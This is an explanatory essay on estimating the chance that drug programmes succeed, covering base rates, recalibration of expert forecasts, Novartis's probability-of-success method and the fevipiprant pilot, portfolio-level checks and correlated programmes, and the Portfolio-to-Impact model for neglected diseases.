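Suppose a cancer drug has both genetic support and a biomarker. Cancer drugs without a biomarker passed phase II 17.4% of the time, which is odds of 0.21. Using a biomarker triples the odds to 0.63, a 39% chance of passing. If genetic support then doubles the odds, the chance rises to 56%.

The 56% estimate is right only if the two features are separate pieces of evidence, and in cancer they often are not. A drug may block a protein that a mutation has made overactive, and the company may test it only in patients whose tumours have that mutation. The mutation is then both the genetic evidence and the biomarker. If the two features are the same fact, the estimate should be 39%, and if they partly overlap, it should be between 39% and 56%.

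The best solution is to find the pass rate for drugs with both features. If there are too few such drugs, a forecaster can apply the stronger adjustment in full and only part of the weaker one. The forecaster should also report the estimates that assume full overlap and no overlap. A statistical model that includes both features can estimate how much they overlap, but it needs many past drugs with only one of the features.

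### Learning from past forecasts

So far, we have assumed a value of r for the drug, but an organisation that has kept its forecasts can estimate it. Here is an invented record of 100 drugs that a company's experts rated before phase II.

| Forecast | Drugs | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 60% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 80% | 30 | 11 | 37% |
| Average 60% | 100 | 29 | 29% |

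The experts could tell the drugs apart to some extent, since the ones they rated higher passed more often. But a 40-point difference in their forecasts corresponded to a difference of only 17 points in pass rates. The value of r for this group is therefore 17/40, or about 0.42.

The forecasts were also 31 points too high on average, and the five-step formula only partly corrects for that. Applied to all 100 forecasts, it would give an average of about 42%, but only 29% of the drugs passed. The formula works best for experts who are right on average but too extreme. If experts are too optimistic overall, as the trial investigators were, their average forecast also needs to be lowered.

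Recalibration makes both corrections. For a new drug that these experts rate at 70%, we start with the actual pass rate of 29% and add 0.42 × (70% − 60%), or 4 points, which gives 33%. This is much lower than the 45% from the five-step formula because recalibration compares the new forecast with the experts' average forecast of 60%, which it is only slightly above, instead of with the base rate. Fitting the same data on the log-odds scale gives about 32%. With many more forecasts, the company could draw a recalibration curve, which shows the actual pass rate at every level of forecast and doesn't have to be a straight line.

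For yes-or-no forecasts, r should come from this kind of comparison, not from the correlation between forecasts and results. Suppose a forecaster gives half of all drugs a 10% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and exactly 10% of the first group and 50% of the second pass. These forecasts need no correction, so r should be 1. But their correlation with the results is only 0.44, because each drug either passes or fails and no forecaster could know which. Using 0.44 in the formula would wrongly lower the 50% forecasts to 39%.

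Even 100 forecasts are too few to estimate r precisely. In the invented record, the true overall pass rate is probably within 9 percentage points of 29%, but r could be almost anything from 0 to 1. The correction to the average is therefore much more reliable than the value of r. A company with few forecasts should combine all its experts' forecasts before estimating a separate correction for each expert. It should count every forecast they wrote down before the results came in, including those for drugs it later dropped.

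Evidence from social science supports the general approach. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed a platform where people had made 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated how large the effects would be, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects were larger. The most accurate forecasts shrank the estimates and gave more weight to people with a good track record. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident people were less accurate. An expert's confidence or seniority is therefore a poor reason to use a higher r.

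### Without a record

Many organisations have no record of their past forecasts from which to calculate r, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking the expert to compare the task with others whose predictability is known. For example, an editor might judge book sales to be less predictable than the temperature two days ahead, which weather forecasters predict very well, but more predictable than stock prices, which hardly anyone can predict. This comparison gives a rough estimate of r.

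They also suggest asking how often the expert could pick the better of two cases. An editor who would pick the better-selling manuscript 80% of the time has an r of about 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Someone guessing would be right half the time and have an r of 0. The investigators who forecast their own trials ranked the successful trial above the unsuccessful one in 76% of pairs, which would give an r of 0.52. But this measures only how well they ranked the trials, so it is a very rough guide for yes-or-no forecasts and doesn't correct an average forecast that is too high.

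Experts are likely to overrate their own ability when they answer such questions. They tend to remember the times when a strong first impression proved right, and results seem more predictable once they are known. It is safer to use published results from people doing a similar task, if there are any. But many published figures describe the average forecast of a large group. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, for example, 208 academics forecast how 15 different incentives and messages would affect people's effort on an online task. Their average forecast was very informative, but averaging cancels out many individual errors, so a single expert deserves a lower r than the group. Predicting the result of a drug trial is also very different from predicting effort on an online task.

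If there is no suitable value of r to borrow, the forecaster can try several. For our drug, an r of 0.2 gives a 37% chance of success and 0.6 gives 54%. A company that would run the trial even at a 37% chance doesn't need a more precise estimate. One that needs at least a 50% chance should look for better evidence about the drug or its experts' record before it decides.

### Common errors

The most common error is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the team reached 70% partly because its drug has genetic support, and shrinking that forecast toward the base rate gives 45%. If someone then doubles the odds because of the genetic support, the forecast rises to 62%, even though the original 70% already included that evidence. A forecaster should either shrink the expert's overall estimate or start from the base rate and add the evidence piece by piece. Doing both separately and comparing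 the answers is also useful.

The same thing can happen with the base rate. If the reference class consists of cancer drugs tested with biomarkers, its pass rate already includes the benefit of using a biomarker, so the team can't count that benefit again.

Another mistake is to correct an expert who has already made the correction. Suppose the expert's first impression was 70%, but they lowered it to 45% after considering the record. Applying the formula with r at 0.4 would reduce this to 35%, which counts the base rate twice. For quantities such as book sales, Kahneman and Tversky's test is to ask an editor what share of similar books made a stronger impression, and what share sold more copies than the editor predicts for this one. If both answers are about 5%, the editor has turned an impression into a prediction, and the estimate still needs correcting. If 5% made a stronger impression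 but 20% sold more copies than the editor predicts for this one, the editor has already moved towards the average.

This test doesn't work for a drug that can only pass or fail. The simplest alternative is to ask for the expert's forecast before showing them the base rate, then ask whether they had a historical rate in mind and how they adjusted it. The organisation should also collect forecasts the same way each time, because a correction based on first impressions will be too strong for forecasts that experts have already revised.

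People also tend to treat a persuasive story as strong evidence. Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found that people with or without training judge how likely an outcome is by how well it fits their impression of the case, with little regard for how common the outcome is or how accurate such predictions are. In their 1977 paper, they describe students who predicted someone's class standing from first-year grades. The students made much the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but they were much more confident with the single B, even though it was less information, because a consistent picture felt more reliable than a mixed one.

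A drug team can have the same problem with an elegant explanation of how its drug works. The explanation may be correct, but most drugs that enter phase II have a good one. If 90% of the drugs that pass had a convincing explanation beforehand, and so did 80% of those that fail, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. That raises the drug's chance of passing from 28.9% to about 31%. A quick way to judge how much weight the explanation deserves is to ask how many failed drugs had an equally good one.

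### Does the correction throw away knowledge?

Experts may object that a formula leaves out what they know about a drug. Kahneman and Tversky discuss a version of this objection, that corrected forecasts stay close to the average and almost never predict an exceptional result. They accept this, but reply that people who can't predict perfectly can identify a few exceptional cases in advance only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. Suppose an expert gives 20 drugs a 90% chance and 9 of them pass. Leaving the forecasts at 90% gives the expert credit for spotting those 9, but a company that planned for 18 successes would have only half of what it needed.

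The correction also keeps much of what the expert knows. If all the drugs have the same base rate and the same r, shrinking the forecasts doesn't change their order, so the company can still choose the drugs the expert thinks are best. And if the expert's past forecasts were accurate, r will be close to 1 and the formula will hardly change new ones. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of weather forecasters, whose ranges for the next day's temperature contained the actual figure about as often as the forecasters said they would. They made similar predictions every day and quickly found out whether they were right. Drug developers wait years for each result, so they have far fewer chances to learn this way.

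The objection is stronger when the expert knows something decisive that is rarely available. Suppose an expert learns that a company has run out of money, and so gives its drug a 5% chance of moving on to phase III. With r at 0.4, the formula would raise this to 19%, which is clearly too high. The value of r came from ordinary forecasts, and this forecast rests on much better information. It makes more sense here to start from the base rate and apply a likelihood ratio for that fact.

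Every team may think its own drug is an exception. Kahneman and Tversky let the expert decide, after hearing the reasons for the correction, whether to accept it, reject it or choose a figure in between. This allows for what the expert really knows, but it also lets an overconfident expert undo the correction. An organisation can limit this by asking the expert for a specific fact about the drug that few others share, and by recording both the corrected forecast and the expert's final one. Once enough results are in, it can compare the Brier scores of the two sets of forecasts to see whether the experts' changes made them better or worse.

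## A worked assessment of one drug programme

The corrections in the previous section used one number for how far to trust an expert. A drug company with trial results can make a more detailed assessment. Novartis does this after phase II, when managers must decide whether to pay for phase III. *Improving the assessment of the probability of success* (Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's method, which combines the record of similar drugs, the drug's own trial results and expert opinion.

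### The practice it replaced

Companies often start from an industry success rate, which the project team then raises or lowers to reflect the drug's particular risks. This is quick, but two teams with the same evidence can make different adjustments. According to a companion paper, *A New Comprehensive Approach to Assess the Probability of Success* (2022), the criteria for these adjustments often aren't documented, so nobody can check them later.

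The companion paper also describes a mismatch between the success rate and the sales forecast. Any approval usually counts as a success in the rate, but the sales forecast is for a drug good enough for doctors to use and insurers to pay for. Multiplying the two overstates the drug's value. Novartis therefore counts a programme as a success only if regulators approve the drug and its measured effects reach the target product profile, a list of the results the company thinks it needs to sell the drug.

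### A benchmark for similar drugs

The method still starts from a base rate, which Hampson and colleagues call a benchmark. They estimated it from a commercial dataset of 7,956 programmes that reported trial results between 2007 and 2018. Of these, 4,652 had started phase II, 1,846 had started phase III and 1,308 had applied for approval.

They fitted a statistical model for each stage instead of picking one reference class from these records. In each model, features of a drug raise or lower its odds of success. The phase II model uses the disease area, the type of molecule, the type of target, whether the drug is given intravenously, and whether regulators have already approved it for another use. The phase III model adds company size, among other things. The approval model uses only the disease area and whether the drug is new, because just 164 applications failed, too few to support many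 features.

A model like this can go wrong if it uses facts that nobody would have known at the time of the forecast. For example, the FDA gives some promising drugs a "breakthrough" designation, sometimes because phase II went well. Hampson and colleagues left the designation out of the phase II model because it could reflect the result the model was meant to predict.

### A prior in two parts

The next step is to turn the benchmark into a prior for the size of the drug's effect. The prior combines two bell curves. One is centred on zero and represents drugs with no useful effect. The other is centred on the effect the company hopes for. If the company hopes for a 10-point improvement on a symptom score, the first curve gives a 1% chance that the true effect is above 10, and the second gives a 1% chance that it is below zero.

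Hampson and colleagues use the benchmark to set the weight on each part of the prior. They imagine a standard set of trials and choose the weights so that a drug drawn from the prior would pass them all at the benchmark rate. If similar drugs usually fail, the "no useful effect" part gets more weight.

The benchmark for this step covers both phase II and phase III, although the drug has already finished phase II. The prior describes the drug before its phase II results, which we then use to update the prior. Starting from a benchmark for drugs that had already passed phase II would therefore count some of the favourable phase II evidence twice.

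### Why strong phase II results shrink

Drugs move on to phase III because their phase II results looked good, and some results look good through luck. Suppose a trial of 200 patients has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the drug improves the score by the hoped-for 10 points. The measured improvement must be at least about 7 points to be significant. A drug with a true effect of 5 points will reach that threshold 29% of the time, and the measured effect in those successful trials will average 9.2 points. If the true effect is 10 points, the measured effect in successful trials will average 11.2.

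Hampson and colleagues cite a proposal, based on a small review of Pfizer's drugs, to cut every phase II estimate by 10%. In this example, the cut would be about right for the good drug, lowering its estimate from 11.2 to 10.1. The weak drug's estimate would still be much too high, at 8.3 when the truth is 5.

The two-part prior's correction depends on the benchmark and the size of the trial. Here is the combined estimate when a trial measures an improvement of 9 points.

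| Patients in the trial | Equal weights (benchmark 30%) | 80% on "no useful effect" (benchmark 14%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 800 | 8.9 | 8.6 |

A measured effect of 9 points could come from a good drug, or from a weak drug whose trial overstated its effect by chance. A lower benchmark means that more of the drugs tested are weak, so the estimate falls further below 9 points. In a trial of 800 patients, chance can explain much less of the result, so the benchmark hardly changes the estimate.

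The company only takes forward drugs with good results, but the estimate doesn't need another correction for this if the prior correctly describes the cases being tested. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves this result. For example, dropping every drug whose trial measured less than 7 points removes none of the drugs that measured 9, so the average true effect of the drugs that measured 9 stays the same.

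That condition is hard to meet, because the benchmark gives only the average success rate. A population in which half the drugs work very well and half do nothing could have the same rate as one in which most drugs work moderately well, but the two would need different corrections. The two bell curves are a convenient assumption about how drug effects are spread.

### The cardiovascular drug

Hampson and colleagues apply the method to an unnamed Novartis pill for a heart, metabolic or kidney condition. Regulators had already approved the drug for other diseases, and its phase III trial was under way but had not yet produced results.

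The benchmark chance of passing phase II was 46% for drugs of this kind, compared with 29% for all drugs. The dataset did not separate early and late phase II, so the researchers assumed a 68% chance of passing each. The benchmark was 70% for phase III and 88% for approval.

The prior had to match the chance of passing on effectiveness alone, which was 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.76, or 39%. A drug from the part of the prior for the hoped-for effect would pass the standard trials about 50% of the time. Even a drug with exactly that effect would often fail, because each trial has a 10% or 20% chance of failing to detect it. A drug from the part for no useful effect would pass about 2% of the time. Weights of 0.77 on the first part and 0.23 on the second bring the average to 39%, so a weight of 0.77 on the hoped-for effect implies a 39% chance of passing, not 77%.

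The drug's only phase II trial measured a biomarker after 12 weeks. The company had hoped for a 25% reduction compared with the control group, and the trial found 23%, with a 95% range of 8% to 36%. This result raises the weight on the hoped-for part of the prior to about 0.93, and the combined estimate stays at about 23%. The prior barely changed the estimate because the result was close to what the company had hoped for and similar drugs had a good record. If the trial had found only a 10% reduction, the prior would have raised the combined estimate to about 13%.

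The drug almost certainly lowered the biomarker, and it had a 99.8% chance of doing so again in phase III. But phase III would measure rates of certain medical events and deaths from a particular cause. Hampson and colleagues cite an FDA report on 22 cases in which phase II and phase III results diverged, including drugs that did well on a short-term measure but showed no long-term benefit.

No data linked this biomarker to those outcomes well enough, so Novartis used structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for turning experts' opinions into probabilities. It convened two statisticians and a clinician from the drug's team and one independent clinician. After reading a summary of the evidence, each expert spread 25 chips over the possible effects on medical events, with every chip representing a 4% probability. They did this once for each of three assumed reductions in the biomarker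 (28%, 24% and 19%), then repeated the exercise for deaths.

When the question is asked this way, the experts estimate only how the biomarker relates to patients' health, while the trial data determine how much the drug changes the biomarker. But three of the four experts worked on the drug, and the organisers ran short of time, so they averaged the answers instead of asking the group to agree on one.

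The average of their answers implied a reduction in medical events of about 21%, with an 80% chance that it was between 7% and 36%. For deaths, the middle estimate was a 13% reduction, though a small increase was possible. The researchers drew 40,000 pairs of effects from these distributions and simulated a phase III trial for each pair.

| Requirement | Chance of meeting it and all those above | Lost per 100 programmes |
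|---|---|---|
| A statistically significant reduction in medical events | 57% | 43 |
| A measured reduction of at least 15%, and fewer deaths | 50% | 7 |
| No safety problem serious enough to stop the drug | 48% | 2 |
| Approval, and all other results in the target profile | 38% | 10 |

The first requirement removes the most trials. The experts' middle estimate of 21% was above the 15% target, but they thought the effect might be much smaller, and a trial can miss a real effect by chance. The second requirement removes trials with significant results if the effect was too weak to sell the drug or deaths did not fall.

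The safety figure comes from the industry record because phase II trials can miss rare side effects. About 15% of phase III failures outside cancer were due to safety. With a 30% chance of failing phase III, the drug has a 4.5% chance (0.30 × 0.15) of failing for safety reasons, and so about a 96% chance of avoiding such a failure.

The estimate for the last requirement starts from the 88% approval benchmark. The team rated five remaining risks as low, medium or high: disagreement with regulators over the trial's design, new safety concerns, other targets in the profile, data quality and manufacturing. It rated all of them low except the other targets, which it rated medium. Novartis had previously asked senior staff how many of 100 programmes with various ratings would fail at this point, so that such ratings could be converted into a probability. Thirty gave usable answers. Applying their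 answers to this drug lowers the odds of success from 7.3:1 (88%) to 4:1 (80%). Multiplying 48% by 80% gives 38%.

This step removes more programmes than the safety requirement and the second requirement together, and it depends heavily on opinion. Survey respondents also saw that regulators had historically approved about 90% of applications, which may have pulled their answers towards that figure.

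Under the old practice, the team would have started from 0.70 × 0.88, or 62%. Part of the drop to 38% comes from the stricter definition of success, which includes a target for the size of the effect. Without that target, the new method would have given roughly 0.57 × 0.96 × 0.88, or 48%. So about 14 points of the difference come from the evidence on this drug and 10 from the definition.

A difference that large can reverse a decision. Suppose a drug that meets its targets would earn $1 billion and the remaining work costs $400 million. A 62% chance of success gives an expected profit of $220 million, while a 38% chance gives an expected loss of $20 million. Hampson and colleagues do not report how the real trial turned out, so the 38% is only an illustration.

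### The fevipiprant pilot

Novartis has published one assessment together with its outcome. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company tested the method in 2019 on fevipiprant, a pill for asthma. The two main phase III trials had almost finished collecting data, but nobody in the exercise knew the results.

Here too, the phase II and phase III trials measured different outcomes. In one phase II trial, the drug had cut the number of eosinophils, a type of immune cell, in patients' sputum by 71% compared with placebo. After combining this result with a benchmark-based prior, the researchers expected a cut of 66%, with an 80% chance that it would be between 52% and 76%. The phase III trials would count asthma attacks over a year and measure FEV1, the amount of air a patient can breathe out in one second.

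Five Novartis experts met for four hours, three of them from outside the drug's team. They followed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, which has these main steps:

1. Everyone reads the same dossier of evidence. This one included 22 trials of other asthma treatments that reduce eosinophils.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. Starting with the extremes makes people less likely to give too narrow a range.
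3. Each expert gives a median, a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and then two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts.
4. The group sees all the answers and discusses the differences.
5. The group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. Experts who still disagree can often accept such a summary.

The experts first supposed that the drug cut eosinophils by 65%. They agreed on a 30% chance that it would reduce attacks by less than 25%, and a 30% chance of a reduction of more than 40%. They then gave a median reduction in attacks for each of four other levels of eosinophil reduction, and separately estimated the effect on FEV1.

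They also had to judge how closely the two effects were related, because the drug needed to succeed on both. They settled on a 70% chance that both true effects would fall on the same side of their medians, compared with 50% if the effects were unrelated. If each effect had a 50% chance of meeting its target, the chance of meeting both would be 25% for independent effects and higher for effects that tended to rise and fall together.

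The benchmark success rates for such a drug were 60% for phase III and 94% for approval, or 56% for both. The full assessment gave it a 4% chance of success, mainly because the experts thought it had almost no chance of reaching its targets of a 40% reduction in attacks and a 120 millilitre improvement in FEV1. If the target had been a 30% reduction in attacks, with no requirement for FEV1, the chance would have been 41%.

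Company leaders sounded more hopeful. On an investor call that July, chief executive Vas Narasimhan said that testing the drug in patients with more severe disease gave the company confidence, according to Endpoints News' *Failed PhIII fevipiprant trials pour more cold water on Novartis' blockbuster R&D*. But an investor call is a poor record of what executives privately believed.

Both trials failed. No dose produced a statistically significant reduction in attacks after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the results almost ruled out the effects Novartis had wanted. The company did not apply for approval of the drug for asthma.

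Holzhauer and colleagues consider the experts' judgements well aligned with these results, but warn against reading too much into one example. The agreement is clearest for FEV1. It is less clear for asthma attacks, because the experts had thought a 40% reduction quite possible. The 4% forecast of success looks excellent. But based on the same experts' judgements, the drug had a 41% chance of success by the looser definition, and it failed by that definition too, so a single failure is compatible with either figure.

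The exercise also used some evidence that the original decision-makers lacked, because it took place four years after Novartis chose to start phase III. Holzhauer and colleagues say that a similar result at the time would have suggested a lower chance of success than the company had assigned, and might have made it reconsider its assumptions about FEV1. We can't tell how much lower the estimate would have been with only the older evidence.

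### What a track record would add

The main argument for the method is that other people can inspect each step. Someone who disagrees with the 38% estimate for the cardiovascular drug can dispute the link between biomarker and outcome, or the survey of senior staff, and recalculate. Hampson and colleagues say their pilots lead them to believe the estimates are more accurate than before. But they designed the method, most of them work for the company, and they present no test of this belief.

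Other companies use similar tools. Dallow, Best and Montague (2017) report in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* that teams at GlaxoSmithKline routinely combine SHELF with a calculation of the probability of success. They found that this made the teams' beliefs and a drug's risks clearer to the people who approve funding, but clearly stated beliefs can still be too optimistic.

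Novartis was still using the benchmark-based prior in 2026. *Duke Industry Statistical Symposium 2026* (2026), a set of Novartis slides from an April talk, applies it to drugs that skip phase II, where it has to take the place of phase II results. Phase III trials of these drugs often include an early check that stops the trial if the drug looks unlikely to work. Passing the check is some evidence that the drug works, so the method raises the forecast by an amount that depends on how strict the check was and how many patients had results by then. The slides don't compare past forecasts with outcomes.

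Researchers have also recently tried to replace some of the expert judgement with data. *Probability of Success under Population Shift for Phase III Trial Planning* (2026) adjusts phase II results when phase III will enrol a different mix of patients. For example, the forecast should fall if a drug works better in younger patients and phase III will include more older ones. This adjustment would have addressed one of the problems with fevipiprant, whose phase III patients had more severe asthma, but it would not have shown how a fall in eosinophils affects asthma attacks.

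Novartis does not appear to have published a comparison of its forecasts with what happened. A large company can make such a comparison. *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) describes an evaluation of 26 years of Eli Lilly's probability assessments. But that evaluation covers Eli Lilly's own approach, so it can't establish whether the Novartis method works.

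A useful test would score three forecasts for each drug, all using the same definition of success: the plain benchmark, the benchmark after the team's adjustment, and the full Novartis estimate. If the full estimate had no better Brier score than the benchmark, it would be hard to justify the two months of work that the fevipiprant assessment took as a way of improving forecasts. The work might still help teams design better trials.

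Even a large company would need years to collect enough cases. The record would also have gaps, because a company that trusts its forecasts will cancel many drugs with low forecasts and never learn whether they would have worked.

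## Checking a whole portfolio

One failed drug, such as fevipiprant, is weak evidence about whether its forecast was right. A company with many drugs can learn more by adding up its forecast probabilities and comparing the total with the number of successes expected from historical success rates, even before any results are in.

Suppose a company has 20 drugs about to enter phase I, and its experts give them an average 25% chance of approval. The forecasts add up to 20 × 0.25, or 5 approvals. At the historical rate of 7.9%, 20 drugs would produce about 1.6 approvals. The sum is valid even if the forecasts differ from drug to drug.

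One drug's failure is only weak evidence that the experts were too optimistic, because a drug fails 75% of the time if the experts are right and 92% of the time if the base rate is right. Twenty drugs are much more informative, as long as their outcomes are independent, meaning that one drug's result doesn't help predict another's.

| Approvals out of 20 | If each drug has a 7.9% chance | If each drug has a 25% chance |
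|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0.3% |
| 1 or 2 | 60% | 9% |
| 3 or 4 | 19% | 32% |
| 5 or more | under 2% | 59% |

If the company ends up with exactly one approval, that result is about 16 times as likely under the base rate as under the experts' forecasts.

The total also makes it harder to defend each forecast as an exception. Any one team may have a good reason to expect better than average, but the forecasts can be right overall only if the company's success rate is more than three times the industry's. Even at 20.7%, the highest rate among the 18 large companies, 20 drugs would produce only about four approvals.

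The historical total should use the success rate for each drug's disease area. At the 2014–2023 rates, ten cancer drugs (4.7%), five drugs for blood diseases (19.1%) and five for infectious diseases (8.4%) would be expected to produce 0.47 + 0.96 + 0.42, or about 1.8 approvals.

If the total is too high, one simple correction is to divide every drug's odds by the same number, chosen to make the total right. Suppose the experts gave ten drugs a 10% chance, five a 30% chance and five a 50% chance, for a total of 5 expected successes. Dividing all the odds by 4.5 lowers the forecasts to about 2%, 9% and 18%, which add up to 1.6 expected successes and keep the drugs in the same order. If the company has evidence that its drugs are better than average, it can aim for a total between 1.6 and 5.

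### Drugs that succeed or fail together

The table above is wrong if the drugs have something important in common. Suppose all 20 act on the same target, and there is a 25% chance that doing so helps patients. If it does, each drug has a 25% chance of approval. If it doesn't, each has a 2.2% chance, perhaps because it could work through some other effect. The average chance is still 7.9%, but the range of likely results is much wider.

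| | Independent drugs | Shared target |
|---|---|---|
| Expected approvals | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance of none | 19% | 48% |
| Chance of five or more | under 2% | 15% |

Experts at this company could easily give every drug a 25% chance of success. That would be correct if the target works, but they would be ignoring the 75% chance that it doesn't. All 20 forecasts would contain the same mistake, so averaging them would not remove it.

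A shared target also makes the results less informative. Twenty failures would be strong evidence against a 25% forecast if the drugs were independent, but if they share a target, the experts may have been wrong only about that target. In this example, the 20 drugs provide about as much information about the company's underlying success rate as six independent ones would.

Investors in start-ups have a similar problem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) considers a portfolio of 40 deals, each with a 2% chance of becoming a "unicorn", a company worth at least $1 billion. The chance of having no unicorns is 44.5% if the deals are independent and 54.6% in a model where their outcomes are linked, so that they tend to fail together. Doubling each deal's chance to 4% helps less when outcomes are linked, lowering the chance of having no unicorns to 33.4%, compared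 with 19.6% for independent deals.

Drug programmes are often linked like this. In *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, Conter and Ion (2025) find that companies increasingly pursue the same biological targets, which makes their approvals more correlated. Alzheimer's researchers had concentrated largely on the process that forms amyloid deposits in the brain, with disappointing results. *Parallel Discovery of Alzheimer's Therapeutics* (2014) proposes funding several distinct approaches at once, which costs more at the start but raises the chance of at least one success. In *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation*, Kumar, Lo and colleagues (2024) describe BridgeBio, a company that applies the same principle to rare and genetic diseases.

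It is hard to know how strongly programmes' outcomes are correlated. *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* calculates that 150 independent drug programmes would have a 98% chance of at least three successes, and contrasts this with a case where the correlation is 10% (0% means unrelated and 100% means they always succeed or fail together). Its warning about correlation draws on the 2008 financial crisis, when correlated mortgage losses surprised investors. By contrast, *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States* assumes a correlation of 90% between gene therapy programmes because they use similar technology.

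Both of these figures are assumptions, so a company should calculate its range of likely results at several levels of correlation. The differences may not change its decision. Lo and Siah find in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects* that correlation makes a large drug fund less attractive to investors, but that the fund remains promising when correlation is moderate.

### The Portfolio-to-Impact model

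Funders of research on neglected diseases can use a ready-made version of this calculation. *Funding global health product R&D* (Terry, Yamey and colleagues, 2018) describes the Portfolio-to-Impact (P2I) model, a spreadsheet developed by a tropical disease programme based at the World Health Organization (WHO). It divides products into 11 types, such as simple vaccines, complex vaccines and diagnostic tests. For each type, it lists a cost, duration and success rate for each phase from late preclinical work (tests before the first human trial) to phase III. The developers took the success rates mainly from records of more than 25,000 candidates and adjusted them using published research and interviews.

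A user enters the number of candidates of each type in each phase. The model then calculates how many should reach the end of phase III and what it would cost to get them there. It counts these as "launches", although the products would still need approval and a manufacturer.

*Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* (Young, Bekele and colleagues, 2020) added more product types, including "unprecedented" vaccines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. These are some of the success rates it used, with the number of preclinical candidates and the money needed for one expected launch.

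| Product type | Preclinical | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Candidates needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vaccine | 41% | 68% | 46% | 71% | 11 | $0.41 billion |
| Complex vaccine | 41% | 50% | 22% | 64% | 35 | $1.06 billion |
| Unprecedented vaccine | 41% | 50% | 5% | 40% | 244 | $5.55 billion |
| Simple new drug | 65% | 60% | 39% | 69% | 10 | $0.13 billion |
| Complex new drug | 55% | 57% | 20% | 40% | 40 | $0.73 billion |

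For an unprecedented vaccine, 244 preclinical candidates lead to 100 in phase I, 50 in phase II, 2.5 in phase III and one launch. Preclinical work costs only $16.6 million per candidate, compared with $223 million for a phase III trial, but it accounts for about $4 billion of the $5.55 billion total because so many candidates have to start.

Young and colleagues found 685 candidates for 35 neglected diseases in August 2017 and had enough information to include 538 in their model. They estimated that developing all 538 would cost $16.3 billion and produce about 128 launches, including 73 diagnostic tests and only two complex vaccines.

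The diagnostics figure is one of the weakest parts of the forecast. The model assumes that every diagnostic that reaches the final stage succeeds. Young and colleagues knew of no published success rates for diagnostics and say that their own may be too optimistic. If only three-quarters of the 73 forecast diagnostic launches happened, the total would fall to about 110.

They also give a range of 89 to 160 launches, based on every success rate being 10% lower or higher. Small errors compound because a candidate has to pass several phases. If all four success rates are actually 10% lower than assumed, preclinical candidates will produce 0.9^4, or 66%, of the forecast launches. The range does not account for chance, or for success rates that are wrong by more than 10%.

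Young and colleagues concluded that highly effective vaccines for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria were unlikely. The 41 HIV vaccine candidates added up to 0.49 expected launches, which the model rounded down to zero, and their figures imply about 0.3 each for tuberculosis and malaria. Each vaccine was unlikely on its own, but the three add up to about 1.1 expected launches. If the candidates were independent, there was roughly a two in three chance of at least one vaccine.

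The expected number of launches can exceed the probability of at least one launch, because it counts every success when two or more candidates succeed. Papers using the model sometimes treat the two as equal. In *Pipeline analysis of a vaccine candidate portfolio for diseases of poverty*, Gunn, Bandara and colleagues (2020) applied P2I to 18 candidates at the European Vaccine Initiative, a non-profit developer, and described the total of 0.69 expected launches as a launch probability. If the candidates are independent, the chance of at least one launch is only about 53%.

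Gunn and colleagues also tried using some of the organisation's own record. In its ten phase I trials, 70% of candidates had advanced to phase II, compared with the model's 50% for unprecedented vaccines. Using the higher rate raised the total only from 0.69 to 0.72, because most of these candidates would still fail in phase II. They call this a significant increase in their abstract, but it is tiny, and ten trials are too few to show that the organisation is better than average.

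Young and colleagues warn that the model is much less reliable for a single candidate than for a large portfolio, because it uses only the candidate's type and phase.

### The 2019 update and later launches

In *Analysis of the health product pipeline for poverty-related and neglected diseases*, Bandara, Chapman and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with candidates from August 2019. For the same 35 diseases, they found 690 candidates, up from 538, and 196 expected launches by 2031, up from 128. Adding more diseases raised the totals to 754 candidates and 207 expected launches, for a total cost of $21 billion.

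Much of the increase came from Ebola. After two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the number of Ebola candidates rose from 20 to 82, and expected launches rose from 2 to 20. Most of the other new launches were diagnostics, so the larger total partly reflects the model's generous assumption about them.

The model now also predicted at least one HIV vaccine and one tuberculosis vaccine. A few candidates can make this much difference because an unprecedented vaccine adds 0.02 expected launches (0.05 × 0.40) when it enters phase II and 0.40 when it enters phase III. Malaria vaccines still added up to only 0.41 expected launches.

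The results so far are mixed. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved Merck's Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, in late 2019, which fits the update's forecast of three Ebola vaccines. One of the two most advanced HIV vaccines failed while Bandara and colleagues were preparing their paper, and another late-stage HIV vaccine trial, Mosaico, failed in 2023. The WHO recommended two malaria vaccines, RTS,S in 2021 and R21 in 2023, although a highly effective malaria vaccine was unlikely according to the model.

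These cases don't show that the model is badly calibrated, because events with a 30% or 40% chance should happen fairly often, and the malaria result depends on whether these vaccines count as highly effective. A proper test would compare the total number of launches with the forecast for each type of product. Nobody appears to have published one, and the forecast period runs until 2031. The test should treat diagnostics separately, because the overall total could be correct even if the forecast was too high for diagnostics and too low for vaccines.

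### The optimizer's curse

A portfolio can also disappoint when its experts have no optimistic bias. Suppose two drugs are each worth $100 million, and each is independently estimated at $60 million or $140 million with equal probability. Both estimates are right on average. If the company always picks the drug with the higher estimate, that estimate will be $140 million three times out of four and $60 million otherwise. The chosen drug's estimate therefore averages $120 million, although the drug is worth only $100 million.

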